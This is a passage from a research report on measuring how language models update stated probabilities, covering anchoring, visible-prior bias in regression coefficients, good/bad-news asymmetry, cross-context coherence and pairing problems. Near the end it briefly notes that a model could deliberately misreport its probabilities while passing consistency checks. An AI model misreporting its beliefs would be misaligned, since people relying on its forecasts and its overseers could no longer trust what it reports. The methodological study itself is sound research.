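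index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) - ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) - ln(low anchor)]

An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and 1 means the estimates differed by the same ratio as the anchors. For a river 1,000 km long, the anchors would be 1,500 and 667 km. A model that answers 1,100 km after the high anchor and 950 km after the low one has an index of ln(1,100/950) / ln(1,500/667), or about 0.18. For probabilities, the index can use log-odds instead of logarithms.

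When asked for a single number, Qwen3-8B, a small open model running without its reasoning mode, had an average index of 0.946. For the river, that would mean estimates of about 1,470 and 680 km, nearly the same as the random numbers. The average for gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model from OpenAI, was 0.039, which would put the two estimates about 3% apart. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol also had small indices. These averages are descriptive, and the formal tests on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b found no reliable anchoring. The formal tests excluded GPT-6.1 Sol and two versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash because a preliminary round suggested that they had already learned too many of the true values.

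The low indices may understate how strongly the same models anchor on questions about the future. A model can ignore a random number when it knows the answer, such as a river's length, but it can't know in advance whether an untested vaccine works. Earlier results also conflict. Jhang cites one group that found less anchoring in larger models and reasoning models, and another that found anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even when the prompt told them to ignore the number.

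Changing the answer format doesn't reliably help. When the models gave five weighted estimates instead of one, the index fell to 0.338 for Qwen3-8B but rose to 0.197 for gpt-oss-120b. Other experiments in the same study counted answers that reproduced a number from the prompt. Such matches were much rarer on response scales shorter than 0 to 100, but the models answered Bayesian problems less accurately. Fewer posteriors identical to the visible prior therefore don't necessarily mean better updating. Some matches are also coincidence, because models often give round numbers such as 50%.

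Leaving the prior visible and telling the model to disregard it may not remove its influence. Jhang tested a similar instruction with outcomes. Models read about a situation and what happened next, then had to set the outcome aside and predict from the situation alone. In four of the six combinations of model and settings, they gave the actual outcome a slightly lower probability, on average, than they had before learning it. When the prompt asked for the same prediction without that instruction, the probability was 3.9 points higher for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.9 points higher for one of the Gemini versions. The instruction therefore affected these models' answers, but it didn't reliably restore the ones they had given before learning the outcome. The cause of the lower probabilities is unclear, and an instruction to ignore the model's own prior might work differently.

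### Longer conversations

A model's own text might affect its confidence more as it accumulates over several turns. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) compared two ways of returning to a question. In one, the model answered and then received four requests to elaborate, with all its earlier replies in the context. In the other, it answered the same question five times in fresh contexts. The preregistered hypothesis was that confidence would rise in the long conversations.

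Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell by 3.2 percentage points on average, compared with 0.4 points in the fresh contexts. GPT-5.2's rose by 0.7 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.1, but neither change differs reliably from zero. Nearly all the change was in open-ended questions, where Claude's confidence dropped from about 87% to 78%. On factual and technical questions, the models started at 98% or higher and stayed there.

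These results are weak evidence. Of the study's 150 questions, only 15 per model went through the long conversations, five of each type. The follow-ups also did more than keep the earlier answers visible. One asked the model what it was most and least confident about, which could lower its confidence by drawing attention to weak points. According to the protocol, the confidence figures came from this same question, which was asked only once per conversation, at a random point, so it's unclear where the separate figures for the first and last turns came from.

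In Harshavardhan's fresh contexts, the average gap between Gemini's confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.327 to 0.005 by the second repetition. The drop is probably an artefact of scoring or data handling, because fresh contexts share no text and the second repetition can't benefit from the first. The paper instead interprets it as a natural improvement that the long conversations suppressed. GPT-5.2's gap in the long conversations grew from 0.355 to 0.629 while its confidence barely changed, which suggests that the accuracy scores were unstable.

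Conversations with another party produce much larger changes. Geng and colleagues asked models to choose between two positions on moral dilemmas and safety questions, before and after ten rounds of debate with a second model. GPT-5 switched sides on 54.7% of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 on 44.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-120b on about a quarter each. When the second model set out to persuade GPT-5 by supplying relevant facts, GPT-5 switched on 72.7% of questions. Most of the change in stated positions came in the early rounds. On a 0-to-100 scale, GPT-5's agreement moved an average of 29 points away from its original side during the debates.

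Some of these switches would have happened without a debate. In the latitude experiment, GPT-4o changed 35.2% of its hidden answers when it received no advice, although those questions were deliberately difficult. GPT-5 probably switches at random much less often. When it researched political topics on the web between the two questions, its answers changed in only 1.7% of cases. If its positions on moral and safety questions are about as stable, the debates caused nearly all of the 54.7%.

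An earlier commitment evidently doesn't stop a model from changing its opinion when the other side keeps arguing. But the result doesn't measure consistency pressure, because the context after a debate contains both the opponent's arguments and the model's own. The model's own text may have slowed the change, or sped it up where the model had to argue for a position it didn't initially hold. Such shifts are also hard to trace to particular sentences. In the reading task, Geng and colleagues removed up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each question, and the size of the shift didn't change in any consistent direction. Masking one stated prior removes a single, known influence, but a researcher would struggle to identify which text to mask after ten rounds of argument.

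## What a visible prior does to the estimated coefficients

If a visible first answer changes the second, it also changes the coefficients estimated from the two. A simple model shows the direction and rough size of the error. The derivation below is original to this report. It leaves out noise in L0, which causes separate errors.

### The pull as a weighted average

Suppose that with no prior in its context, the model would follow the Grether equation, so its posterior log-odds would be b·L0 + c·λ. With the prior visible, it reports a weighted average of that posterior and the prior it stated earlier:

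L1 = (1-w)·(b·L0 + c·λ) + w·L0

The weight w is the strength of the pull. At w = 0 the visible prior has no effect, and at w = 1 the model repeats it whatever the evidence. In the vaccine example, a visible prior of 50% lowered the posterior from 73% to 68%, which corresponds to a w of about 0.24. Collecting the terms in L0 gives

L1 = [b(1-w) + w]·L0 + c(1-w)·λ

A regression on same-dialogue reports therefore estimates b(1-w) + w instead of b, and c(1-w) instead of c.

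Suppose a model has a prior coefficient of b = 0.7 and an evidence coefficient of c = 0.8, and the visible prior pulls its posterior with weight w = 0.4. The estimated prior coefficient is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.82, and the estimated evidence coefficient is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The model's base-rate neglect is worse than its conservatism, but the researcher would report mild neglect and severe conservatism. Under the same pull, a perfect Bayesian would have estimated coefficients of 1 and 0.6, and would appear conservative with no base-rate neglect.

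A single item can mislead in a different way. In the earlier example with a prior of 30% and a Bayesian posterior of 56%, this model would answer 57% without the pull, because its two faults nearly cancel, and 46% with it.

The pull multiplies the prior coefficient's shortfall from 1 by 1-w, which reduces it from 0.30 to 0.18 in the example. The pull can bring this coefficient closer to 1 but never past it. It also shrinks the evidence coefficient towards zero, so a model that overreacts to evidence can look correct. With c = 1.25 and w = 0.2, for example, the estimate is exactly 1. People who remember a prior don't always have a low evidence coefficient. In a log-odds regression on their theft stories, Albertazzi and colleagues found a prior coefficient below 1 and an evidence coefficient above the Bayesian value. If the prior pulled those answers too, both coefficients would be even further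 from 1 without the pull.

The researcher can't recover w from same-dialogue data alone, because she has two estimates and three unknowns. Estimates of 0.82 and 0.48 fit the model above, but they also fit one with b = 0.82, c = 0.48 and w = 0, or one with b = 0.64, c = 0.96 and w = 0.5. If she also runs conversations with the prior masked, she can estimate b and c directly and then calculate w in two ways. The evidence coefficients give w = 1 - 0.48/0.8 = 0.4, and the amounts by which the prior coefficients fall short of 1 give w = 1 - 0.18/0.30 = 0.4. If the two values differ by more than sampling error, the weighted average doesn't correctly describe what the visible prior does.

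Even a good fit wouldn't show whether the model moves every posterior partway toward the visible prior or just copies the prior in some conversations. Copying it in 40% of conversations would give the same two coefficients.

*Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) includes a similar equation for people, with one weight on the prior and another on the Bayesian posterior. The posterior already includes the prior, so the total coefficient on the prior is the sum of the two weights. If the weights are w and 1-w, the equation is the pull model for someone who would otherwise be Bayesian.

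### Effects on the good-news/bad-news asymmetry

In the base example, the model starts at 50% and answers 73% after good news and 31% after bad news, so A is about 0.19. A visible prior can change A in at least three ways.

If the pull is equally strong after both verdicts, it multiplies both evidence coefficients and the asymmetry A by 1-w. With w = 0.4, the posteriors become 64% and 38%, and A falls to about 0.12. The sign of A stays the same, and so does the ratio of c_good to c_bad, about 1.24. If the answers scatter as much as before, the researcher needs about 2.8 times as many items to detect the smaller asymmetry as reliably.

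A boost towards the model's first answer has a larger effect. Suppose the researcher first asks whether the vaccine will work, and the model answers "yes" although its probability is almost exactly 50%. Seeing that "yes" then adds 0.3 to its log-odds after either verdict, which raises the posteriors to 78% and 38%. The formula for A counts the boost once for each posterior, so A rises by 0.6, to 0.79. If the model had answered "no", the same boost towards "no" would have lowered A to -0.41, and the researcher would have reported that bad news moves the model more.

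A boost of 0.3 is much smaller than the 1.35 that Kumaran and colleagues estimated for a visible choice in trivia questions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a related effect in six open models, which gave their own answers up to 26% higher confidence than identical answers supplied by a user. Neither result shows how large the boost would be after a model states a probability, but both make some boost plausible.

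The boosts cancel on average if the model first picks the favourable side in half of the items. If it does so in 70%, they add 0.6 × (0.7 - 0.3) = 0.24 to the average asymmetry. Such an imbalance is likely. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested 16 models on 60 inverted pairs of scenarios and found that 14 leaned towards optimistic forecasts, while Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet leaned towards pessimistic ones. If these leanings decide which side a model picks first, an identical boost would give the two groups asymmetries of opposite sign. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the companies had trained their models to treat good and bad news differently.

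A boost also affects the prior coefficient. With priors of 60% and 40%, the log-odds are +0.41 and -0.41, and a boost of 0.3 pushes both away from zero. The regression overstates b by 0.3/0.41, or about 0.74, so a true value of 0.7 becomes 1.44. An equal pull couldn't raise the estimate above 1, so a value that high points to a boost or to a model that already gave its prior too much weight.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, ran a related test by regressing the change in a model's probability on its prior probability. A Bayesian's changes can't be predicted from the prior, so the slope should be zero. A pull that shortened every change by the same fraction would keep a Bayesian's slope at zero, but a boost would make it positive, because high probabilities would tend to rise and low ones to fall. The researchers found positive slopes in forecasting, value-laden questions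 and reviews of academic papers, which fits a boost better than a pull. However, they took the prior from the opening of a model's output and the posterior from its end, and a second model judged both from the text. The first model's arguments could therefore have moved its probability even if a visible number had no effect.

Finally, the model may resist evidence against its first answer more than evidence for it. A model with c = 0.9 for both good and bad news has a true asymmetry of zero. Suppose its first answer is "yes", and the pull is 0.1 when the verdict agrees with that answer and 0.4 when it doesn't. Its log-odds then rise by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 after good news and fall by 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 after bad news, so the researcher finds an asymmetry of 0.27. If the first answer were "no", the researcher would find -0.27.

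Varying the strength of the evidence reveals a boost or a constant drift, but not resistance, because resistance grows with λ just as a true asymmetry does.

People show a similar resistance. In *Information Processing and Commitment*, Falk and Zimmermann (2018) found that people who wrote down a first estimate before receiving more information neglected new and challenging information, and their final beliefs were less accurate. They attribute this to a wish to act consistently.

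The evidence from language models is mixed. Gemma 3 12B overweighted opposing advice even when its first answer was visible. But in the trivia model fitted by Kumaran and colleagues, showing the first answer reduced the weight on opposing advice by about 10%, from 3.13 to 2.82. Most of the language model's tendency to keep its first answer came from the boost. When opposing evidence gets too much weight overall, the false asymmetry changes sign.

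### Separating favourable from confirming evidence

Both the boost and the resistance depend on whether evidence confirms or contradicts the first answer. If the model starts out optimistic on every item, good news always confirms its answer and bad news always contradicts it. No regression on those items can fully separate the effect of the news being good or bad from the effect of it confirming or contradicting the first answer, so the researcher has to vary the two independently.

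She can do this with two vaccines. Vaccine A did well in a small early trial, and the model gives it a 60% chance of working. Vaccine B did poorly and gets 40%. The panel then gives each vaccine a favourable or unfavourable verdict. The table shows how far, in log-odds, the posterior moves in the direction of the verdict for a model with b = 1 and c = 0.9 for both kinds of news. The "resistance" column uses pulls of 0.1 and 0.4, and the "boost" column uses a boost of 0.3 and no pull.

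| Evidence | Example item | Resistance | Boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable, confirming | Vaccine A, at 60%, gets a favourable verdict | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| Unfavourable, confirming | Vaccine B, at 40%, gets an unfavourable verdict | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| Favourable, disconfirming | Vaccine B, at 40%, gets a favourable verdict | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Unfavourable, disconfirming | Vaccine A, at 60%, gets an unfavourable verdict | 0.54 | 0.60 |

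A study that used only vaccine A would find a false asymmetry of 0.27 from resistance or 0.60 from the boost. Using all four items removes it, because the average movement is then the same for favourable and unfavourable verdicts. The difference between confirming and disconfirming verdicts remains, and the researcher can report it separately. Base-rate neglect also cancels out of the comparison between good and bad news, because the priors are equally far from 50%.

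Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017), in *The Heart Trumps the Head*, used this design with people before the 2016 US presidential election. They asked participants whom they wanted to win and whom they expected to win, then showed them polling results that favoured one of the candidates. For someone who wanted Trump to win but expected Clinton to, a poll favouring Trump was desirable but disconfirming. The 811 participants in the analysis moved more towards the evidence when it favoured the candidate they wanted. They also moved more when it contradicted their expectation, which is the opposite of confirmation bias.

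The scale probably caused that second result, because many participants were already almost certain and confirming polls couldn't move them much further. Among the 370 participants with less extreme expectations, the median movement was 2.01 points for disconfirming polls and 1.78 for confirming ones, a negligible difference. It was 3.08 points for desirable polls and 0.71 for undesirable ones. Jhang notes the same problem in language models, where strengthening evidence can't raise a prior of 100%. Log-odds don't solve the problem, because they are infinite at 100%, so the researcher needs items with priors nearer the middle.

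The verdicts also need to match. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) offers a way to write them, using supporting and refuting evidence that differs only in the direction of the effect. The vaccines themselves can still differ in ways that matter, since the model had a reason to doubt vaccine B. Tappin and colleagues had a similar limitation, because they couldn't assign people's hopes or expectations at random. With a language model, the researcher can write "yes" into one copy of the transcript and "no" into another, so that the same vaccine appears in all four combinations of answer and verdict. But the planted answer may contradict the model's own view, and the model may correct it rather than defend it.

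The distinction matters in medical forecasts. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) compared how far models changed a patient's estimated risk after worsening and after matched improving evidence. Worsening evidence moved the estimate further, by 4.8 percentage points when the evidence was subtle, 12.1 when moderate and 19.7 when strong. An estimate of 20% has more room to rise than to fall, but adjusting for this didn't remove the gap for moderate and strong evidence. But when the estimate is low, worsening evidence is also disconfirming, and adjusting for room doesn't account for that. The missing comparison is with patients whose estimated risk is already high, for whom worsening evidence confirms the estimate.

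### When the pull is part of the answer

A researcher studying how models behave in conversation can object to calling any of these effects a bias, because 0.48 is the right evidence coefficient for her purpose. With a prior of 50% and λ = 1, it predicts a posterior of 62%, while the "corrected" coefficient of 0.8 predicts 69%. He et al. make a similar choice, measuring "expressed beliefs" because these are closer to what users experience. They leave open whether models have beliefs in the human sense.

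An answer given without a visible prior may not be the model's real opinion either. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked models for an answer and a confidence rating, then let them either give that answer to a fictitious user or say "I don't know". In nearly every combination of model and dataset, confidence on a labelled scale predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. A stated number may therefore partly reflect the model's readiness to stand by an answer, even before it sees that answer again. However, the models were rating finished answers, and forecasts of uncertain events may behave differently.

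The objection is sound for predicting behaviour, but it doesn't justify calling every measured asymmetry a response to good and bad news. With a boost of 0.3 and a true asymmetry of 0.19, the average A is 0.43 in a set of conversations where 70% of first answers are optimistic, and 0.19 in a set where optimistic and pessimistic first answers are equally common. Both averages describe real conversations, but a researcher can't predict one from the other without knowing how often the model's first answer was optimistic.

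An effect that is typical of conversation can still be harmful. In Falk and Zimmermann's experiment, committing to an estimate made people's final beliefs less accurate. He and colleagues found that models whose updates were more predictable from their priors also made less accurate forecasts. A user who reads 62% where the evidence supports 73% gets a worse forecast, even if the researcher has described the model's behaviour correctly.

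## Whether answers from separate contexts express one set of beliefs

Asking for the posterior in a fresh context removes the influence of a visible prior. But a researcher who subtracts one answer from the other and calls the difference a change of belief assumes that each answer reports a probability the model attaches to the claim itself, so rewording the question would not change the number. She also assumes that both numbers belong to one set of beliefs, so the 50% from one context is the belief that the panel's verdict changed in the other.

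The second assumption, that both answers express one set of beliefs, can fail even though the same weights produce them. The weights determine how the model responds to each prompt, but they don't guarantee that its responses to different prompts are consistent. Researchers can test for consistency by checking whether the probabilities obey the rules that any single distribution must satisfy.

### Coherence in separate chats and in one chat

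In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) ran such a test on questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasts about politics, economics and technology. They looked for *Dutch books*, sets of bets that each look fair by the bettor's own probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. For example, if someone gives a vaccine a 60% chance of working and a 50% chance of failing, they should think 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it works, and 50 cents a fair price for one that pays $1 if it fails. Both tickets together cost $1.10, but exactly one will pay, so the buyer is certain to lose 10 cents.

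The team checked three rules in ten scenarios each. The table gives one example of Gemini 2.5 Pro violating each rule. The last column shows how a model could obey the rule if its first answer were visible.

| Rule | Questions asked in separate chats | Gemini's answers | Way to comply when the first answer is visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation: an event and its opposite add up to 100% | Will China blockade Taiwan before September 2026? Will it not? | 35% and 88% | Subtract it from 100% |
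| Monotonicity: a stricter condition is never more likely | Will Russia hold at least 70% of Donbas in late October 2026? At least 75%? | 60% and 80% | Don't go above it |
| Extensionality: two descriptions of one event get one probability | Will an India–Pakistan conflict kill at least 1,000 people before 2027? Will the death toll reach four figures? | 3% and 10% | Repeat it |

The other two models were Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B, both open. In separate chats, almost every combination of model and rule had violations in more than half of the scenarios. When the team asked the same questions in one chat, with the earlier questions and answers still in the context, violations became much rarer for all three models, falling to 10% of scenarios for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma.

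The figures for separate chats probably overstate the disagreement between contexts. The team counted every deviation as a violation, however small, and seems to have asked each question only once, at a temperature of 0.7. If the invented model that answers 50%, 60% or 45% gets the same question in two fresh contexts, its answers differ 62% of the time. It would usually fail the extensionality test, even though both answers come from the same distribution. In one chat, its first answer would be in the context, and it could avoid these failures by repeating that answer.

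Sampling noise alone could therefore produce a contrast much like the one the team found. It is less likely to explain the largest gaps, such as the one in the two Taiwan answers, which add up to 123%. But the team printed those examples as illustrations, and they may not be typical. Asking each question 20 times in fresh contexts and testing the averages would show how much disagreement remains.

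Some question pairs also lack the exact logical relation the rules require. One pair treats Elon Musk's removal as Tesla's chief executive and his still holding the post in January 2027 as opposites, although he could also resign. Another treats courts blocking restrictions on mail-in ballots as the same event as courts striking them down, although a court can block a measure temporarily. Qwen gave 70% to blocking and 60% to striking down. Those answers are coherent if the two events differ, but the team lists them as a violation.

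### Two explanations for coherence in one chat

Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply elementary probability rules but have no common representation that persists across conversations. If that is right, dialogue may help a model express beliefs it already has. In separate contexts, the model may interpret "blockade" differently each time or start from a different argument. In one conversation, the earlier exchange fixes both, and the later answers follow from the same understanding.

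Alternatively, the answers may be coherent only because they appear in the same conversation. After "35%", a model can write "65%" without any opinion about Taiwan, just as it would have written "88%" after "12%". The result would look much like consistency pressure. Models can do the arithmetic. In another of the team's experiments, the prompt described invented proteins and gave all the probabilities needed to identify one from a measurement. Gemma gave the leading candidate 64% with reasoning off and the correct 97% with reasoning on.

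Reversing the order of the questions would help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose 35% for a blockade and 88% against are typical of Gemini's answers in fresh contexts. If the model gets its second answer by subtracting the first from 100%, asking about the blockade first yields 35% and 65%, while asking about its absence first yields 88% and 12%. The answers in each chat add up to 100%, but the probability of a blockade is 35% in one and 12% in the other. If the chat instead brings out a belief the model already has, both orders should give about the same probability of a blockade.

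A researcher could also change the visible "35%" in the transcript to "10%". If the model then gives 90% to the absence of a blockade, it has used the planted number. An answer near 65% would suggest an opinion that doesn't depend on that number. The researcher could also mask the numbers and keep the questions. If violations stayed rare, the shared questions would be enough to produce coherence, and if violations returned to their former rate, the model must have needed the numbers. Filbry and colleagues report none of these variations, so their results fit both explanations.

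*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* gives some indirect evidence from a riddle game in which a model picks a secret target and answers yes-or-no questions about it. The models' answers implied different targets as the game went on. A single conversation evidently doesn't give a model a lasting state beyond the text. A model's forecasts about Taiwan could be steadier, however, because they draw on information in its weights that is available at every turn, whereas a secret target is an arbitrary choice.

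Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had a model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one context, one letter per line. They used the model's token scores to calculate the probability of each letter as the list grew. A coherent forecaster that learns nothing new and gives option A 60% on the first line should still give it 60%, on average, on the sixth.

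When Llama 3.1 8B answered a commonsense question repeatedly, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The researchers suggest that the list of earlier answers summarizes the model's own uncertainty, which the model then reproduces. They suppressed most of the drift by drawing five answers without the instruction to answer repeatedly and putting them into the prompt.

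In that experiment, the model's answers became stable after it had its own earlier answers to read. This fits better with the model making its answers consistent than with it expressing a fixed belief. However, the instruction to produce a list could have caused part of the initial shift, because it changes the task. Kim and colleagues also point out that stable averages are necessary for coherence but don't prove it. Individual lists could still vary in ways that cancel out.

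### From related events to priors and posteriors

None of these experiments compares a prior with its posterior. Filbry and colleagues asked about related events given the same information, while a study of belief updating asks about one event given different information. A model can fail one test and pass the other. Suppose a model adds 0.5 to the log-odds of whatever claim it reads. If the odds were even before this addition, it would give the vaccine a 62% chance of working and a 62% chance of failing, which violates normalisation because the total is 124%. But the addition is the same before and after the evidence, so it doesn't affect the change in log-odds. Another model's probabilities might always add up to 100% but move only half as far as the evidence warrants.

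The *law of iterated expectation* does connect the two reports. It requires the prior to equal the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by how likely the model thinks each piece of evidence is:

prior = P(favourable) × posterior if favourable + P(unfavourable) × posterior if unfavourable

In the vaccine example, a 50% prior makes the two verdicts equally likely, so the model that answers 73% after good news and 31% after bad news has an average posterior of 52%, two percentage points above its prior.

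Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, applied this test to medical diagnosis. They withheld one fact about a patient and asked each model for the probability of disease without that fact, the probability of disease given each value the fact could take, and the probability of each value. The tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. The models were GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

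For comparison, the researchers trained two statistical models on the true probabilities, one with the withheld fact and one without. Separately trained models don't satisfy the law exactly either, so their error shows the size of gap to expect from ordinary estimation. The language models' gaps were typically much larger, and no model was consistently the best.

A researcher who studies how models respond to good and bad news can't simply discard those that fail this test. The model in the vaccine example fails because it responds more to good news, the effect she wants to measure. A model that answers 62% and 38% passes the test exactly, even though its answers move only half as far as they should in log-odds.

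Imran and colleagues tested how a language model updates on evidence. They measured the probabilities it assigned to "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" as the end of "My favourite author is", first without and then with the sentence "I prefer reading social observers." In a third context, they measured the probability it assigned to that sentence given each author. If the probabilities from all three contexts belong to one distribution, the change in the log-odds between the two authors equals the log likelihood ratio from the third context.

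Across 6,460 such comparisons, the correlation between the two quantities ranged from 0.48 to 0.74 in the models listed and was higher in larger models. The researchers used exact token probabilities, so sampling noise did not affect the results. Unrelated answers would have had a correlation near zero, so answers from separate contexts share a good deal of structure. But the slope was only 0.30 to 0.48, whereas a Bayesian's would be 1. The researchers don't know why, although the slope was lower when the evidence was an unlikely piece of text. They tested only models without assistant training, the largest with about 15 billion parameters, so current assistants may differ.

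Agreement between contexts may also depend on the subject. Filbry and colleagues had models play Twenty Questions about animals. They compared the probability a model gave each animal after a series of answers with the probability implied by its separate judgements, which it made by playing a given animal and answering one question at a time. Without reasoning, the two sets of probabilities diverged after a few questions. With reasoning, Gemma's stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. Whether a penguin swims is a well-known fact, so a model's separate answers about it should vary little, while its separate forecasts could vary much more.

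A failure of the shared-belief assumption would also distort the prior coefficient. If the two contexts drew on unrelated beliefs, the prior report on an item would not predict the posterior report on that item, and the regression would estimate b near zero. The researcher would report base-rate neglect, even though the prior was never present in the second context for the model to neglect. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that models' beliefs moved most when the first data arrived, and interpreted this as data overwriting most of the prior. A separate-context study could not distinguish an overwritten prior from a missing one.

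### When the model's own likelihoods are wrong

All of these tests treat the rules of probability as the standard, but Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*. They compared models' posteriors with the product of the models' own priors and likelihoods, and called the deviation from a Bayesian update the *information processing gap*. According to Filbry and colleagues, the measure is a Kullback–Leibler divergence over four fixed hypotheses, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they become more different.

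Chen and colleagues tried several ways of having a model update on evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while with others the model seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rule of thumb often gave better results on the task than exact Bayesian calculation. They infer that the models' probabilities are inaccurate, so combining them correctly gives a poor answer.

In the vaccine example, suppose the model gives a prior of 50% and, in another context, puts the chance of a favourable panel at 90% if the vaccine works and 20% if it doesn't. These numbers imply a posterior of 82%. When asked directly, the model gives 73%, which is nine points too low by its stated likelihoods but correct for a panel that is right 73% of the time. A regression that takes λ from the stated likelihoods would estimate an evidence coefficient of 0.66, while one that uses the panel's record would estimate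 1. The 0.66 reflects a disagreement among the model's answers, and a researcher shouldn't report it as a weak response to evidence.

### Whether a model needs credences

Whether language models have credences, or degrees of belief, is disputed. The Dutch book argument assumes a bettor who will trade at the prices their probabilities imply, but a model has no money to lose and hasn't offered to bet. Yamin and colleagues raise the possibility that a stated probability is "simply an individual text output disconnected from any other output or decision". In that case, answers from two contexts would be like answers from two strangers who have read the same books. If one stranger gave a blockade a 35% chance and the other gave its absence 88%, the probabilities would sum to more than 100%, but neither stranger would be incoherent.

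This objection undermines the claim that a model has broken a norm that applied to it, but measuring updating does not require that claim. If "belief updating" means only a change in stated probabilities, as it does for Atwell and colleagues, the 21-point rise between fresh contexts in the vaccine example counts as updating whether or not the model has credences. Researchers have long taken this approach with people, whose probabilities are often incoherent too. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* found that models depart systematically from probability theory in ways that resemble human departures.

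The measurement needs stable reports, which are hard to get. When Filbry and colleagues replaced "at least 1,000 deaths" with "four figures", Gemini's answer rose from 3% to 10%. That is a change of 1.28 in log-odds, more than the 0.99 that the panel's verdict should cause, though the rewording added no evidence. Part of the change may be sampling noise, and the rest may be a *prompt offset*, a stable shift caused by the wording.

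Stability also varies between models. Yamin and colleagues asked for the same diagnoses but told the models that a squared-error rule would score their answers. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, this changed the probabilities about as much as repeating the original prompt did. Llama 4 Scout's answers changed considerably more. A researcher can run the same check before trusting a difference between two contexts.

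If a model's reports are stable, a researcher can say that favourable verdicts move its answers further than unfavourable ones. To say that the model misjudges evidence by its own standards, she also has to show that its answers express one set of beliefs. The violations on forecasting questions make that doubtful for single answers, and nobody has yet shown whether averaged answers express one set of beliefs.

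Decisions are another way to test whether stated probabilities reflect anything beyond the wording of a prompt. Yamin and colleagues asked each model in a separate context whether to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability contained everything the model knew about the patient, the decision would not improve predictions of who was ill. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decision added information. Adding it to the stated probability reduced the squared error of predictions by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

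The stated probabilities were therefore incomplete, but for the stronger models they captured most of what the decisions revealed. In nine of the 16 combinations, the models' choices also shifted reliably towards diagnosis-like actions as the stated probability rose, and only one clearly went against this pattern. In the study of biochemical experiments, models' stated beliefs also agreed well with the options they selected. These tests only compare one kind of output with another, so a model could pass them all and still deliberately misreport its probabilities, as Yamin and colleagues acknowledge.

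## Why separately sampled priors and posteriors cannot be paired

Suppose a researcher asks for the vaccine prior in ten fresh contexts and for the posterior in ten more. A regression needs one prior and one posterior in each row, but she cannot tell which prior goes with which posterior, even if all twenty answers express the same set of beliefs.

This problem rarely comes up with people. If someone says "50%" and later "73%", the two answers can be paired because the same person remembered the first answer, or at least understood the question the same way both times. If a clinic surveys a hundred patients before and after a treatment and then loses their names, the correct matching still exists, and anyone who found the list of names could restore it. Statisticians call such data *shuffled*. *Minimax Optimal rates of convergence in the shuffled regression, unlinked regression* (2024) distinguishes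 them from *unlinked* data, where the two sets of values can come from separate samples.

Answers from separate contexts are unlinked because language models keep no memory between runs, as *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) points out. The fourth prior and the seventh posterior share the question and the model's weights, but so does every other pair, so there is no original matching to recover.

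All ten priors and all ten posteriors concern the same vaccine, so the researcher can still compare them as groups and do the same for the next item. OpenAI says it may change its server configuration a few times a year, and answers from before such a change could differ from later ones. That would be a reason to compare priors and posteriors from the same period, but it wouldn't pair individual answers.

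Masking the prior leaves the same problem, even though both reports come from one conversation. If a placeholder replaces the "50%" and no hidden reasoning remains in the context, the posterior can't depend on whether the model said 50% or 60%, so the two numbers aren't a real pair. They are a real pair if the prior stays visible, but then the first answer may influence the second.

### One answer at temperature zero

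At temperature zero the model should give one prior and one posterior per item, so there is only one way to pair them. But each answer is then the model's most likely one, which can be quite different from its average answer.

Suppose the invented model answers 50%, 60% and 45% with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a weak piece of evidence changes those probabilities to 0.4, 0.45 and 0.15. The average answer rises by less than two percentage points, from 52% to just under 54%, but the answer at temperature zero jumps from 50% to 60%. Slightly weaker evidence would have left it at 50%. Temperature zero also doesn't remove prompt offsets, because a wording that shifts the whole distribution usually shifts its most likely answer too.

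Temperature zero doesn't guarantee a single answer either. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the variation to rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on how many requests the server processes together, which changes with demand from other users. According to tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026), Thinking Machines sent the same request to a large Qwen model 1,000 times and got 80 different completions, which first diverged at around the 103rd token. When the company fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 completions were identical. A number given alone ends long before the 103rd token, so it would probably vary less than one that follows a page of reasoning.

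With some models the option no longer exists. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

### Shared seeds and shared noise

A more promising idea is to use the same random numbers in both runs. Software that samples tokens gets these numbers from a generator, and a *seed* fixes the sequence the generator produces. One could call a prior and a posterior a pair if they came from the same seed.

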